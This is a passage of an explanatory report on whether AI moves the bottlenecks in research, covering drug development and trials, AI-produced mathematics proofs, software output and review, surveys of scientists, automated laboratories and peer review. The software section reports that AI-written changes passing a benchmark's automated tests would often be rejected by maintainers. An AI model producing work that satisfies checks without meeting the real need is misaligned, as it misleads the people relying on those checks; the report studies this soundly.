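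Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* summarises the four causes proposed in the 2012 paper. A new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators have asked for more evidence after each scandal, starting with thalidomide. Companies with high profits got used to solving problems by adding money and staff. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of working in people.

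The decline in R&D productivity stopped around 2010. Scannell describes a modest rise since then in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, but calls the trend flat in the interview with Lubroth. Approvals have roughly doubled from the earlier rate of 20 to 30 a year, but many of the new drugs treat rare diseases and so reach fewer patients. The average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*.

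The number of drugs in development grew faster than approvals. It rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025 before falling slightly, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. The count includes approved drugs being tested for new uses, so it only roughly measures the queue for approval, but it suggests that a shortage of candidates did not limit approvals.

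### Better tests or more candidates?

Scannell and Bosley argue that the main constraint is the predictive validity of laboratory models, such as diseased mice or cells in a dish. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks drug candidates in nearly the same order as tests in patients would. They measure this by the correlation between the model's results and those in patients, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a useless one.

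Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients. A company scores many candidates in a laboratory model and takes only the top scorer into trials. If laboratory scores and effects in patients both follow a bell curve, the top scorer has these chances of working:

| Correlation with results in patients | 1,000 candidates tested | 10,000 tested | 100,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 6% | 7% |
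| 0.3 | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 44% |

With a correlation of 0.2, testing 100 times as many candidates helps less than raising the correlation to 0.3, because the top-scoring molecule in a poor model scores well mostly because it suits the model. At 0.4, raising the correlation by another 0.1 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many candidates. Screening also helps more when predictive validity is higher, with the same tenfold increase adding 2 percentage points in the top row and 11 in the bottom one.

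Scannell and Bosley get similar results across much of the range they examined, and adding more tests doesn't easily make up for poor ones. In one of their examples, a tenth of the candidates would work and each test passes the top tenth. Finding one success takes 14 candidates with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, but 70 with three tests in a row that each have a correlation of 0.6.

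These calculations show how much predictive validity could matter, but they don't measure the validity of actual models. Companies rarely know whether a mouse model has a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, because they test few of the candidates it rejects in human trials. The claim that models have become less predictive over time is therefore a hypothesis. Scannell suggests that good models, such as those for bacterial infections and high blood pressure, led to good drugs, and that once those drugs lost patent protection and became cheap generics, companies moved on to diseases with poor models, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers. The rise in rare-disease drugs fits this explanation, because researchers can often build a good model of a disease caused by a single faulty gene.

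Better models would save a lot of money. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 are approved, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* attributes about 75 percent of research costs to failures. If the success rate doubled to 20 percent, companies would pay for four failures per approved drug instead of nine, and the cost of each approved drug would fall by about 40 percent. But a company that pays for a better model may not get this benefit. Once it publishes early trial results, competitors can pursue the same target without having paid for the model.

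### How the Covid-19 vaccines took 11 months

Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took less than one, counting from the publication of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing the trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
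| Phases 1 and 2, until phase 3 began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3, until the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. The time saved compared with earlier vaccines came largely from how companies and governments organised the other steps.

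Moderna ran several steps in parallel. It began phase 2 in May and phase 3 in July, while it was still following the volunteers from the earlier phases. During the first human trial, rather than before it, researchers tested whether the vaccine protected monkeys.

The US government committed about $955 million to Moderna's vaccine development and trials, and then up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Moderna could therefore build up production during the trials. A company spending its own money would normally wait for results, because most candidates fail.

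Several regulators also switched to rolling review, assessing data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. In December the FDA granted an emergency authorisation, which requires less follow-up than full approval. It granted full approval in January 2022.

Phase 3 was harder to compress. Participants received two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second, which together took about three of the four months. The trial also had to wait until enough participants caught Covid-19. Moderna enrolled 30,000 volunteers during a severe epidemic, and by the end of November 196 of them had fallen ill, including 185 in the placebo group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long, or far more volunteers, to collect as many cases.

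The vaccines show that much of the usual ten years was spent waiting between steps, and that institutions could remove those waits when they had enough money and urgency. But they don't show that other medicines could be developed as quickly. Researchers had already spent years working out how to stabilise the spike protein of related coronaviruses, and the vaccine turned out to be 94 percent effective. After four decades of well-funded work on HIV, researchers still don't know how to make a vaccine that works.

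### What AI has sped up before trials

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. Drug designers often want to know the shape of the protein they are targeting, and finding it used to take long and expensive experiments. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, reports a study of AlphaFold 2's effects. Researchers who built on it were significantly more likely to publish new protein structures, and these were less similar to structures already known. The effects on patents, clinical articles and research on disease were moderate and mixed, and often no larger than those of other leading work in structural biology.

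Five years may be too short for an effect on medicines to appear. Early adopters of AlphaFold 2 may also have differed from other researchers, so the study can't fully isolate the tool's effect. But the pattern is what one would expect if the shape of the target was seldom the main obstacle.

AI also appears to save time in designing molecules. In *AI Meets IPF*, the drug company Insilico Medicine says it takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to having a candidate for trials, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in the industry. If a medicine normally takes 10 to 15 years to develop, saving about 1.4 to 2.9 years makes the whole process only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast.

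Faster design could help more than this if it led to better candidates. In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell warns that a company that trains AI on the results of bad laboratory models will only get wrong answers faster. He is more hopeful about companies that start from human data, or that build realistic models and then use AI to run them at scale. In the table of correlations, a company moves right if its AI only produces more candidates and down if its AI predicts how patients will respond. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that such prediction is difficult because each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, unlike the automatic checks available in mathematics.

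### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) collected clinical trial results up to 2023 for drugs from AI-focused companies. In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs (88 percent) succeeded, compared with an industry average of roughly 40 to 65 percent. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. A molecule's chemical properties matter most in phase 1, while phase 2 also tests whether acting on the target helps patients. The results suggest that AI has improved the molecules more than the choice of targets. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, however, since the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

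Insilico's rentosertib is a test of AI in both target selection and molecule design, since AI helped with each. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Getting from target discovery to a drug candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

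In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested three dosing schedules of the drug against a placebo in 71 patients for 12 weeks. They were mainly testing safety, and similar shares of patients had side effects in all four groups. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

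That difference of about 119 millilitres is promising, but chance could explain it. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a range of about −10 to 250 millilitres, which includes zero. Recursion, another AI-focused company, saw similarly promising early results with its drug REC-994 but dropped it in May 2025, when longer follow-up failed to confirm the benefit.

The phase 3 trial of rentosertib will be a much better test. It will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose. The company named its candidate in February 2021, so more than five years of further work have already followed the 18 months of discovery.

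Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, has already succeeded in phase 3. The Japanese company Takeda reported the results in December 2025. But an approved psoriasis drug already acts on the same protein, so the target was well established. The result is good evidence for computer-aided chemistry but provides little evidence about whether AI can find new targets.

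### Which parts of a trial could be shorter?

The length of the rentosertib trial depends on recruitment as well as the year of treatment. If each centre enrols one patient every two months, it will take about 14 months to enrol 320 patients, and the last of them will finish a year later. Doubling the number of centres would shorten recruitment by about seven months, but each patient would still need a year of treatment.

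Much of that year is due to biology, because the disease progresses slowly and a drug that slows it needs time to produce a measurable difference. AI might find an early sign, such as a change in blood proteins, that predicts the later outcome. Regulators already accept some early signs as substitutes for the outcome, called surrogate endpoints, but these can mislead. In 1989, the suppression of irregular heartbeats was a common surrogate for survival, and a large American trial found that two drugs that achieved it increased deaths. A surrogate therefore also needs high predictive validity, which researchers can establish only with trials that follow patients to the real outcome.

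The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is meant to detect. With as much variation between patients as in the phase 2 trial, researchers would need about 40 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 119 millilitres, and about 160 to detect half that difference. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, relies on this relationship in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), arguing that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work. If AI finds drugs that are twice as effective, trials will need only a quarter as many patients. That is correct, but it assumes that AI will have solved how to choose the right target.

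AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs, even if the drug is no more effective. A program can predict how each patient would do on placebo, and researchers then compare the actual results with the predictions. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, this removes a quarter of the variation, so a trial that would have needed 320 patients needs only 240. The European Medicines Agency endorsed such a method in 2022.

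Recruitment depends heavily on how health systems organise trials. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled Covid-19 patients in ordinary hospitals, used short forms and compared several drugs with a single control group. Within about 100 days it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by a third. The trial was quick partly because patients were plentiful and the outcome, death within 28 days, could be observed soon after enrolment. AI can search medical records for suitable patients, but doctors still have to invite them and get their agreement.

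Rules account for some of the remaining time. The FDA normally takes about a year to review a new drug, or eight months for a priority one. In 2025 it announced a scheme that aims for one to two months. AI can help companies write applications and help reviewers check them. Other rules protect patients, so relaxing them can put them at risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some researchers proposed giving volunteers a vaccine and then infecting them on purpose, so that trials would not have to wait for natural infections. The first study that deliberately infected people with the virus began in Britain in 2021, after regulators had already authorised several vaccines.

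If AI greatly increases the number of plausible drug candidates, there may be too few patients willing to join trials. Scannell sees signs of such crowding in cancer research, where high drug prices have drawn many companies to the same few targets. He suspects that this has raised their failure rate, though he has not seen a proper analysis.

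## Where has the limit moved in fields where AI does much of the thinking?

Drug developers can check an idea only by giving the drug to patients and waiting. In mathematics, a computer can often check a proof in minutes, and in software, it can run a program's tests. AI now does much of the thinking in mathematics and software, so these fields are a good test of whether fast checking prevents a new bottleneck.

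### Mathematics after the proofs

In 2026, AI systems began solving many famous open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI systems have not just been disproving false conjectures. The ranking probably favours old problems, and how often papers mention a problem is only a rough guide to how much its solution matters.

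The largest single release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the problems are fully solved and another 27 percent are solved in special cases. It estimates that each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and failed on about nine out of ten, so finding a proof is still the limit for most of them.

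OpenAI supplied a complete proof for 42 percent of the 372 problems in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step against fixed rules. People can therefore know that such a proof is valid without trusting its author or reading all of it. Experts have to check the other results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

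### Stating the right theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but it cannot check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 in them gives 0. A careless subtraction can therefore make a formal statement false, or much easier to prove than the real problem. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof.

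In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that lists questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but it caused confusion until readers soon noticed that the version on the site was much easier than another that Erdős and his collaborators had published.

Four days after OpenAI's release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) list this problem, specification, among their three main objections to automated proofs. Still, specification leaves people much less work than they had before. A statement may fill half a page when its proof fills hundreds, and many of the definitions it relies on come from a shared library that other mathematicians have already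 used and corrected. The work is greatest in new fields, where someone has to write the definitions first.

### Understanding the proofs

A valid proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and where else the method might work, so somebody has to study the proof. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses from the days after OpenAI's release. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, expects checking and digesting all of those proofs to take months, and found that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". Nicholas Williams writes that the end goal must always be human understanding.

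Reading can reveal connections between solutions, as it did for Roman Sauer. Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, and found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Someone who knows where a method came from can see such a connection and may think of a third use for the method.

Each result took three hours of computing, but if a specialist needed two weeks to read each manuscript, all 722 would take one person about 28 years. The world's tens of thousands of research mathematicians could manage that total, but only a few may be able to read any particular proof quickly. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Thang Luong, who led work on a proof-writing system there, predicts "proof indigestion".

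DeMillo and Lipton take a harsher view. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read, criticise, generalise and reuse the proof. This process depends on a limited supply of attention, and they call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because it uses up so much of that supply. The mathematician Bessis (*The fall of the theorem economy*, 2026) also holds that mathematics produces understanding as well as theorems. One of the results Bessis is proudest of takes a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right, so counting theorems would miss most of what made it valuable.

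In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results but has no doubt that some would follow if the relevant mathematicians understood all the new ideas. Aaronson allows that people could leave the understanding and applying to AI too. An AI system that can build on its own proofs does not have to wait for people to read them. The shortage of human attention would then limit what people know about mathematics, while new theorems, and perhaps applications, kept accumulating. Whether human understanding is the bottleneck therefore depends on whether the goal is theorems, applications or human knowledge.

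### Choosing problems

*Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes how little effort it now takes to try to solve a published problem with AI. A user can give a leading model a link to the problem, add a few words of encouragement and wait an hour or two. Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, considers a list of open problems an obvious target for such attempts.

Good problems may therefore become scarcer than good solutions. Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and that gives them long-term goals and a measure of progress. Williams points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. Alex Davies of Google DeepMind can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians make sense of the results and decide what to pursue next.

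AI systems can also propose conjectures, and may become good at it, but no program can certify that a question is worth asking in the way that Lean certifies a proof. The best evidence usually comes years later, from whether other people have found the answer useful, so feedback on choosing questions is much slower than feedback on proofs.

### Why more code is not more software

AI has raised the output of code even more than the output of theorems. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. According to the filing, Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

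These figures measure an input to software. A customer benefits only after someone has decided what to build, reviewed the code, tested it, deployed it and fixed what broke. The consultancy Bain & Company (2025) estimates in *From Pilots to Payoff* that writing and testing code takes 25 to 35 percent of the time from first idea to launch. If the share is 30 percent and this work becomes 45 times as fast, Amdahl's law makes the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. Engineers can also use the saved time to attempt more, as Gustafson's users did with larger computers, so 1.4 is too low for a team with many useful projects waiting. The number of lines is also a poor measure because AI models may write longer code than necessary, and some of it is soon discarded.

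Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, found signs of a queue at the review stage in records from more than 10,000 developers (*The AI Productivity Paradox*, 2025). Teams that used AI heavily completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The average pull request was 154 percent larger, review took 91 percent longer, and the number of bugs per developer was 9 percent higher. Faros AI found no clear improvement in the performance of whole companies. These results are what one would expect if reviewers became the bottleneck, though teams that adopt AI early may also differ from others in other ways.

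DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams every year about how often they deliver changes and how often those changes fail. In 2024 it estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5 percent fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2 percent fall in stability. By 2025, greater AI adoption went with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Teams had apparently learned to deliver more changes, but their testing had not kept up.

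AI can also write tests and review code. This helps with errors that a test can catch, but somebody still has to know whether the tests cover what users need, just as somebody has to check that a Lean statement matches the intended problem. The research organisation METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

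An earlier METR experiment (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is useful mainly as a warning about self-reports. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks and could use AI on a random half of them. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap between belief and measurement still matters because most of the evidence about laboratory science consists of scientists' accounts of their own work.

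### What 637 scientists report

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) classified a sample of about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialised models such as AlphaFold, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They found that scientists use general language models mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions in a particular field, so the two are complements. The table gives the main survey answers.

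| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI every day | 47% |
| Main bottleneck moved downstream in the past two years | 44% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| Physical experiments and data collection are the main limit | 24% |
| Spend over a tenth of the time saved on checking AI's output* | 89% |
| Spend over a quarter of the time saved on checking* | 46% |

*Among scientists who save time with AI.

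Researchers who save time by using AI save just under seven hours a week on average. Mihai Codreanu explains to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the effort needed to check AI output varies by field. Mathematicians and computer scientists can check a proof or a program at their computers. Researchers in health and life sciences, who spend the largest share of their saved time on checking, often have to check a prediction by running a laboratory experiment.

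Scientists put about a fifth of the time they save into experiments and data collection, the bottleneck, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study. That adds about 1.4 hours a week to the nearly eight that researchers in many fields already spend on this work. The extra time could raise the number of experiments by about a sixth if staff time is the limit, but it will help much less if the limit is equipment or living cells.

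These answers have weaknesses. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers found respondents through online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. The respondents also reported on themselves and had to compare the present with two or three years ago. Google employs many of the authors and sells AI, so it has an interest in large estimates of the time AI saves. The backlog is a less flattering finding, but it also supports the case for spending more on laboratories that would test AI's predictions.

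A growing backlog is also weak evidence that the bottleneck has moved. In the imaginary laboratory described at the beginning, experiments were already the limit, so a hundredfold increase in ideas lengthened the queue without moving the bottleneck. Some of the 41 percent may be in the same position, and others may have lost staff or funding. The question about the main limit is more direct. Physical experiments and data collection were the most common answer, but three-quarters of the scientists named something else. Even in the physical sciences and engineering, only about 30 percent gave that answer.

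Records of how scientists use AI, which don't depend on memory, support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude and compared them with how researchers spend their time. Relative to the time a task takes, scientists used Claude two to four times as much for the fifth of tasks that suit AI best. They hardly used it for the fifth that suit it least, which include most physical work. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. Both companies sell AI, and chat records leave out any checking that scientists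 do at the bench.

### What automated laboratories can run

The obvious remedy for a shortage of experiments is to automate them too. In an automated laboratory, robots measure and mix materials, move samples between instruments and send the results to a computer, which may choose the next experiment. Automation works best when the steps are standard and the samples are small, identical and easy to measure.

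In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making protein with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. Ginkgo's robots tested the mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of making protein this way fell by 40 percent. Because no cells had to grow, the robots could run thousands of reactions at once and measure them soon afterwards.

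In July 2026, the US National Science Foundation awarded $20 million to Northwestern University's DREAM Cloud Lab, which will let researchers request a protein with a certain function. AI will design candidates, and machines will make and test them. DeepTech reports that the laboratory plans to produce and characterise over 300,000 proteins in four years. That works out to about $67 of grant money per protein. The average cost is low because so many proteins share the same equipment, and a laboratory that needed only a few hundred could not match it.

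James Zou of Stanford University, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that scientists can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials pose safety risks that software does not.

Fast robots can also move the limit to interpreting the results. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, using software to identify the products from X-ray measurements. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials, partly because the automatic analysis was unreliable and had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

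Robots can run many biological experiments at once, but they don't shorten the time cells and animals take to grow and age. Human cells that divide once a day need 20 days to grow from one cell to a million. In the BRCA1 experiment that tested almost 4,000 genetic variants together, the cells still had to grow for 11 days. Mice gestate for about three weeks and take several more to mature, and a study of whether a drug extends their lives takes two years or more. If each experiment takes three weeks and its result determines the next, a laboratory can complete only 17 rounds a year.

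Governments and companies are paying for more laboratory capacity. The National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated facilities. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and DeepMind also pays independent scientists to test hypotheses from its AI.

### Could better choices shrink the backlog?

A laboratory that can run only 17 rounds of experiments a year gains a lot if it needs fewer. AI that is good at choosing experiments could therefore ease the bottleneck that AI-generated ideas have made worse. As evidence, people often cite two cases involving Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

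José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The first was the team's own, that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. This is impressive, but the team had spent most of the decade finding evidence for the hypothesis, and Penadés could recognise the right answer only because of that work. According to a 2025 New Scientist report, Co-Scientist also had access to a 2023 paper by the same group that described how the elements involved steal tails from viruses, so it started much closer to the answer.

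The second case includes new experiments. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis (scarring). He chose two drugs from the literature, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. If a laboratory can find two promising drugs by testing three, it does not need to test hundreds. But five drugs is a small sample. If two of the five work and someone divides them at random into groups of two and three, both successes land in the larger group 30 percent of the time. Google DeepMind also chose which cases to publicise.

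*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), a more controlled study, suggests how much the choice of measurements can matter. AI models had to discover a law in a simulated system with three variables by deciding what to measure. Scientists often prefer the simplest model that fits the data and run experiments where rival models disagree. Together, these habits can leave errors undetected where all the models agree and are wrong, because no experiments are run there. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the true law in all 10 trials in which it measured at least three positions along one of the variables. The study recommends spreading early measurements across unexplored gaps and then concentrating on anything unexpected. This means running some experiments that look uninformative, and real systems have far more than three variables to cover.

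Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on the Co-Scientist team, told R&D World that the limit is starting to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. Iyer similarly argues in *Does AI speed up research?* that research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, remains the bottleneck. These views could both be true even while experiments are scarce, as they were when the imaginary laboratory picked the 10 best of 4,000 ideas.

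Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though many seem worth considering. If most are poor, a good ranking could let researchers discard them without testing, but if most are plausible, it would only set the order of testing. Codreanu expects AI to help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each criterion, because a hypothesis that is easy to test may be worth little, and the most valuable ones may be expensive to test and unlikely to succeed.

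Scientists may already be choosing projects that are easier to test. Nearly half of those surveyed said that AI encourages safer, more incremental projects in their own work, although most also said it had broadened research agendas in their field. AI is best suited to projects with plenty of existing data and a clear measure of success, which are also the quickest to check. A laboratory that favours these projects can shorten its backlog while producing less important results on average.

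## Can reviewers, funders and research institutions keep up?

After an experiment confirms a hypothesis, other scientists can rarely build on it immediately. Reviewers have to judge the result, a funder has to pay for the next step, and people in the field have to notice the work and trust it. All of this takes expert attention, and much of it happens on a fixed schedule. In the imaginary laboratory, review became the bottleneck as soon as the number of experiments doubled.

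### More papers than reviewers

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, which review full papers and reject roughly three-quarters of them. These conferences release unusually good figures on their reviewing load. The table combines a count for 2025 from Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, with figures from ICLR (2026), ICML (2026) and Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*.

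| Conference | Submissions for 2025 | For 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) | 11,603 | 19,525 | 68% |
| International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | 12,107 | 24,661 | 104% |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | About 15,000 | Over 30,000 | About 100% |

In 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for ICLR, or about four per reviewer and four per submission. The number of reviewers had grown by only 18 percent in a year. Conferences increasingly require authors who submit papers to review others, so the number of reviewers depends on the number of authors. If AI lets each author write twice as many papers, submissions double but the number of reviewers stays the same.

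AAAI nearly tripled its committee to over 28,000 people while submissions doubled. But in a fast-growing field, most available recruits are newcomers, who may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design.

AI is only part of the reason submissions have grown, since they were rising quickly before it could write a passable paper. But it has added the work of checking whether references are real. Many ICLR submissions cited publications that do not exist. Software flagged suspicious references, but some of those were real, so the organisers rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it.

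### Caps on papers and applications

Each author may submit at most 20 papers to ICLR 2027, and only one of them may be a paper on which no author has enough publications to qualify as a reviewer. If authors do not withdraw the excess, ICLR will reject papers at random until everyone is within the limit.

These caps will probably remove few papers. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026. About a fifth of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40 percent of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. The second cap would therefore have affected at most 8 percent of submissions, while submissions grew 68 percent in one year. ICLR expects that share to be much higher in 2027. It also concedes that this cap gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade authorship.

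Another advantage of a cap is that authors have to choose their best work. They usually know which of their papers are weak, but they have no reason to hold those back when submissions are free and unlimited.

Other institutions have also set limits. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before review, stopped taking survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, has limited each scientist to six applications a year since September 2025. One scientist had submitted more than 40 in a single round. NIH acknowledged that few people exceed six. Its cap, like ICLR's, therefore stops extreme cases but does little if thousands of scientists go from one application to two.

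### What AI reviewers catch and miss

AAAI has run the largest test of AI reviewing. Biswas and colleagues built a system that wrote a clearly labelled AI review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference. It examined each paper in five stages, from the framing of the problem to the significance of the result. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. The system finished all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar each. The conference's review process still ran from August to November, because the AI reviews didn't replace any of the human ones.

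Authors and committee members who answered a voluntary survey rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead on finding technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain errors. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to find, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that it judged novelty and importance badly. Only 14 percent of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

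The team then planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The system caught 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It did best on errors of correctness (76 percent) and worst on flaws in a paper's claims about its significance (45 percent). The team did not give human reviewers the same test, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

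The AI reviews contained no scores either, so the pilot cannot show how often they would have led to the same decisions as human reviews. Human reviewers often disagree with each other. In 2021 NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Jayaram and colleagues, the committees disagreed about 23 percent of the papers, compared with 35 percent if they had chosen at random. Each committee accepted about 23 percent of the papers, so each rejected roughly half of those the other accepted.

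Jayaram and colleagues developed a tool at Google that authors can use to check papers before submitting them. It divides a paper into sections, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and combines the findings into one report. They tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers that had been corrected or retracted because of errors. It found 26 of the 29 known errors, while a single run of the same model found 16. All of the papers contained errors, so the test does not measure how often the tool flags errors in a correct proof.

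Pilots at two conferences suggest that false objections are common. Authors used the tool on more than 4,700 submissions to ICML and to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35 percent said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix, and 31 percent ran new experiments because of its feedback. Only 65 percent said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. The pilots used a 2025 model, and current models should make fewer mistakes.

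### Who checks the AI reviewer?

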